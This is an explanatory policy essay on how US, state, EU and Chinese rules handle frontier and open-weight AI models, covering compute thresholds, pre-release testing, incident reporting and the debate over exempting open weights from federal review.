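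The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put a civilian agency in charge of overseeing the most advanced models. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, says this oversight should happen "where it can be seen and questioned". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure and court review, and would apply these protections to open-weight models too.

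### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Before releasing such a model, every developer must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions.

Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Their reports on new models must summarise these risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A company that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation.

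Under California's law, developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to tell the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the Californian law closely but shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours. It also creates a state office to oversee the largest developers.

Neither law exempts open-weight models. California's definition of releasing a model includes letting others modify or copy it, so it covers downloads as well as online services. Some duties become irrelevant once the weights are published, such as describing how the company protects its unreleased weights from theft.

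The laws do more to make developers explain their safety tests than to improve those tests. They do not require a government institute or outside auditor to examine the model, or specify which tests a developer must run. The developer of an open-weight model could comply without trying to fine-tune the model for harm, though its report would at least show readers what it had assessed. A company that does not follow its own published framework breaks the Californian law.

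### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. All developers that offer such models in the EU must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties. They must still publish the data summary, but don't have to publish the data itself.

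To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or limit the number of users. Meta's Llama 3.1 has open weights but does not qualify, because its licence requires very large companies to ask Meta for permission.

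The EU AI Act's exemption for open models does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models trained with fewer. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

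A common rule of thumb for the number of training operations is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so they take much less computation to train.

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above the EU threshold? |
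|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | No |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

None of the three reaches the 10^26-operation threshold in the American state laws. DeepSeek V3 shows that counting operations can miss a capable model. It was among the best open-weight models when it came out and became the basis for the DeepSeek model that CAISI tested in 2025, yet training it took only about a third of the computing that triggers the EU's presumption. The Commission can correct for this by designating smaller models, but only if someone has tested them and noticed what they can do.

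### What the EU Code of Practice adds

The EU AI Act does not specify how to carry out an evaluation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral were among the first to sign its chapter on safety. Meta refused to sign the code. A developer that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

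Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk before release. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they cannot find qualified evaluators after a proper search. After release, they must give some outside researchers free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. Publishing the weights is one way to do this. They also promise not to retaliate against researchers who test in good faith and follow certain rules. Brundage and colleagues recommended this kind of safe harbour.

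The code treats openness as a factor in risk. It asks developers to make safeguards robust against attacks, including fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to release the model. This is hard to do for open-weight models because no current safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning, so a developer might have to show that the model is acceptably safe without its safeguards. The code also drops its security requirements for a closed model if a more capable model is already free to download, since a thief would gain little.

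Developers send most of the details to the EU's AI Office and publish only summaries, where these help to reduce the risk. But the rules are public, so a developer in any country can find out what it has to do.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the EU market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1, must comply by August 2027.

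The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this would not remove copies people had already downloaded. The Act's preamble says early notice to the Commission is especially valuable for models that a developer plans to release openly, because the rules are harder to apply after release.

### China

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public within the country. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The measures exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. They therefore impose duties on Moonshot AI for its chatbot but do not require a separate review of the weights it publishes for the rest of the world.

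TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, explained in 2024 how to do the assessment. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and must try at least 1,000 of them on its model, which must answer at least 90% acceptably. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. To catch models that refuse too much, the company uses a third set of questions, of which the model may refuse no more than 5%.

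Most of these questions concern forbidden political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters. They measure the behaviour of the service rather than the dangerous abilities of the model, so a good result does little to show what an attacker could do after removing the safeguards. Under the same document, companies that build on someone else's model had to use one registered with the authorities. This gives the state some control over which open-weight models Chinese businesses offer to the public, but not over private or foreign use.

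The second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, pays more attention to open weights than the first. It warns that flaws in an open model can spread to products built on it, and that criminals can use such models to make malicious ones. The framework is non-binding guidance. The rules that Z.ai and Concordia AI released in November 2026 are also voluntary, but they are much more specific about fine-tuning and staged release.

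### The dispute over the American exemption

Supporters of the exemption emphasise the benefits of open weights for users and researchers, including the extra testing that Nvidia expects. The Business Software Alliance says that businesses across many industries benefit from open-weight models, partly through lower costs. Nvidia staff took part in the White House meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump the week before. Nvidia therefore had a chance that most small developers lacked to argue for an exemption, though this does not prove that the company was responsible for it.

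The main argument for also reviewing open models is that a developer can hardly recall one after release, as PYMNTS points out. Nolan notes that the exemption leaves out the Chinese models that US officials worry about most.

Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, replies that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the framework depends on developers cooperating voluntarily, which the government does not expect laboratories in rival countries to do. Hoefer is right that an American review cannot stop a Chinese release, so the framework has little effect on Moonshot AI, but that does not justify exempting Nvidia or Amazon.

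### Is testing pointless if anyone can remove the safeguards?

The June order requires tests of what a model can do. These tests still apply after someone removes a model's refusals, because a model that can break into well-defended networks keeps that ability. Safeguard tests are less reliable for open-weight models. It makes little sense to spend a month measuring how often a model refuses if a user can remove its refusals in an afternoon.

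Capability tests are arguably more useful for open models, because the developer cannot add a filter or suspend accounts after release. If a test reveals a dangerous ability before then, the developer can still delay the release, retrain the model to remove some of the knowledge, or keep the weights private.

Early access for trusted partners would also give defenders time to prepare, even if the government did not intend to block the release. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 four days before its weights were due to be released. That gave some warning, but most organisations could not repair anything in four days, so thirty would be better.

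The current review process would need changes. Limiting who can use the model makes sense if it will stay closed. Permanent security around the test would achieve less for weights that will be public in a month, although preventing a leak would still matter until the release decision was made.

### Can governments enforce limits on open weights?

A strong objection to banning open weights is that a ban would leave existing copies in circulation and would not stop someone in another country from publishing similar weights. A review before release is much easier to enforce because it involves one known company and a file that has not left its computers. Under a voluntary scheme, developers of either open or closed models may refuse the review.

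Foreign competition strengthens the objection. Delaying the release of Amazon's Ergo by a month would hardly have limited attackers, who could have used Kimi K3.1 Pro, a more capable Chinese model. The delay might also have pushed some American businesses towards Kimi.

However, the framework applies only to models with state-of-the-art abilities, so an open-weight model well behind the best closed ones would not need a review even without an exemption. The exemption matters only when an open model reaches the frontier, which is when its release could do the most harm. The extension that WIRED described would close this gap without affecting most open developers.

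The wording of the threshold would still matter, because "state-of-the-art" is a moving standard. If open-weight models stay about five months behind, an open model could match today's most dangerous closed model next spring and still not be reviewed, because closed models would have improved by then. A threshold set at a fixed level of hacking ability would cover that model. The June order allows such a threshold, but the benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA has chosen one.

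### Would review burden small developers?

A government review involves expenses such as secure computers, detailed logs and staff to answer questions, which do not vary much with a company's size. They are minor for Google but could be serious for a laboratory with 20 employees. A month's delay also hurts a company more when it has only one model to sell and rivals release new ones every few weeks.

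Thresholds can exempt most small developers. The largest Olmo 3 model, for example, falls far below the EU threshold. California goes further and reserves most duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and a small company could build a very capable one by spending investors' money or improving someone else's open weights.

The government can also pay for the tests, as it does when CAISI evaluates open-weight models. The developer would mainly have to provide the weights early and wait. A safe harbour could make this more attractive by giving developers that complete agreed tests before publishing some legal protection if others later misuse the model. The safe harbour would need to require tests of fine-tuned versions, or companies could qualify with tests that missed the main risk of open weights.

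Not all small developers see exemption as an advantage. Some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval, and companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. A bank choosing between a reviewed closed model and an unreviewed open one may well pick the first, although the review tested only for dangerous abilities, not for reliability in banking. Letting open developers volunteer for the same tests would remove this disadvantage.
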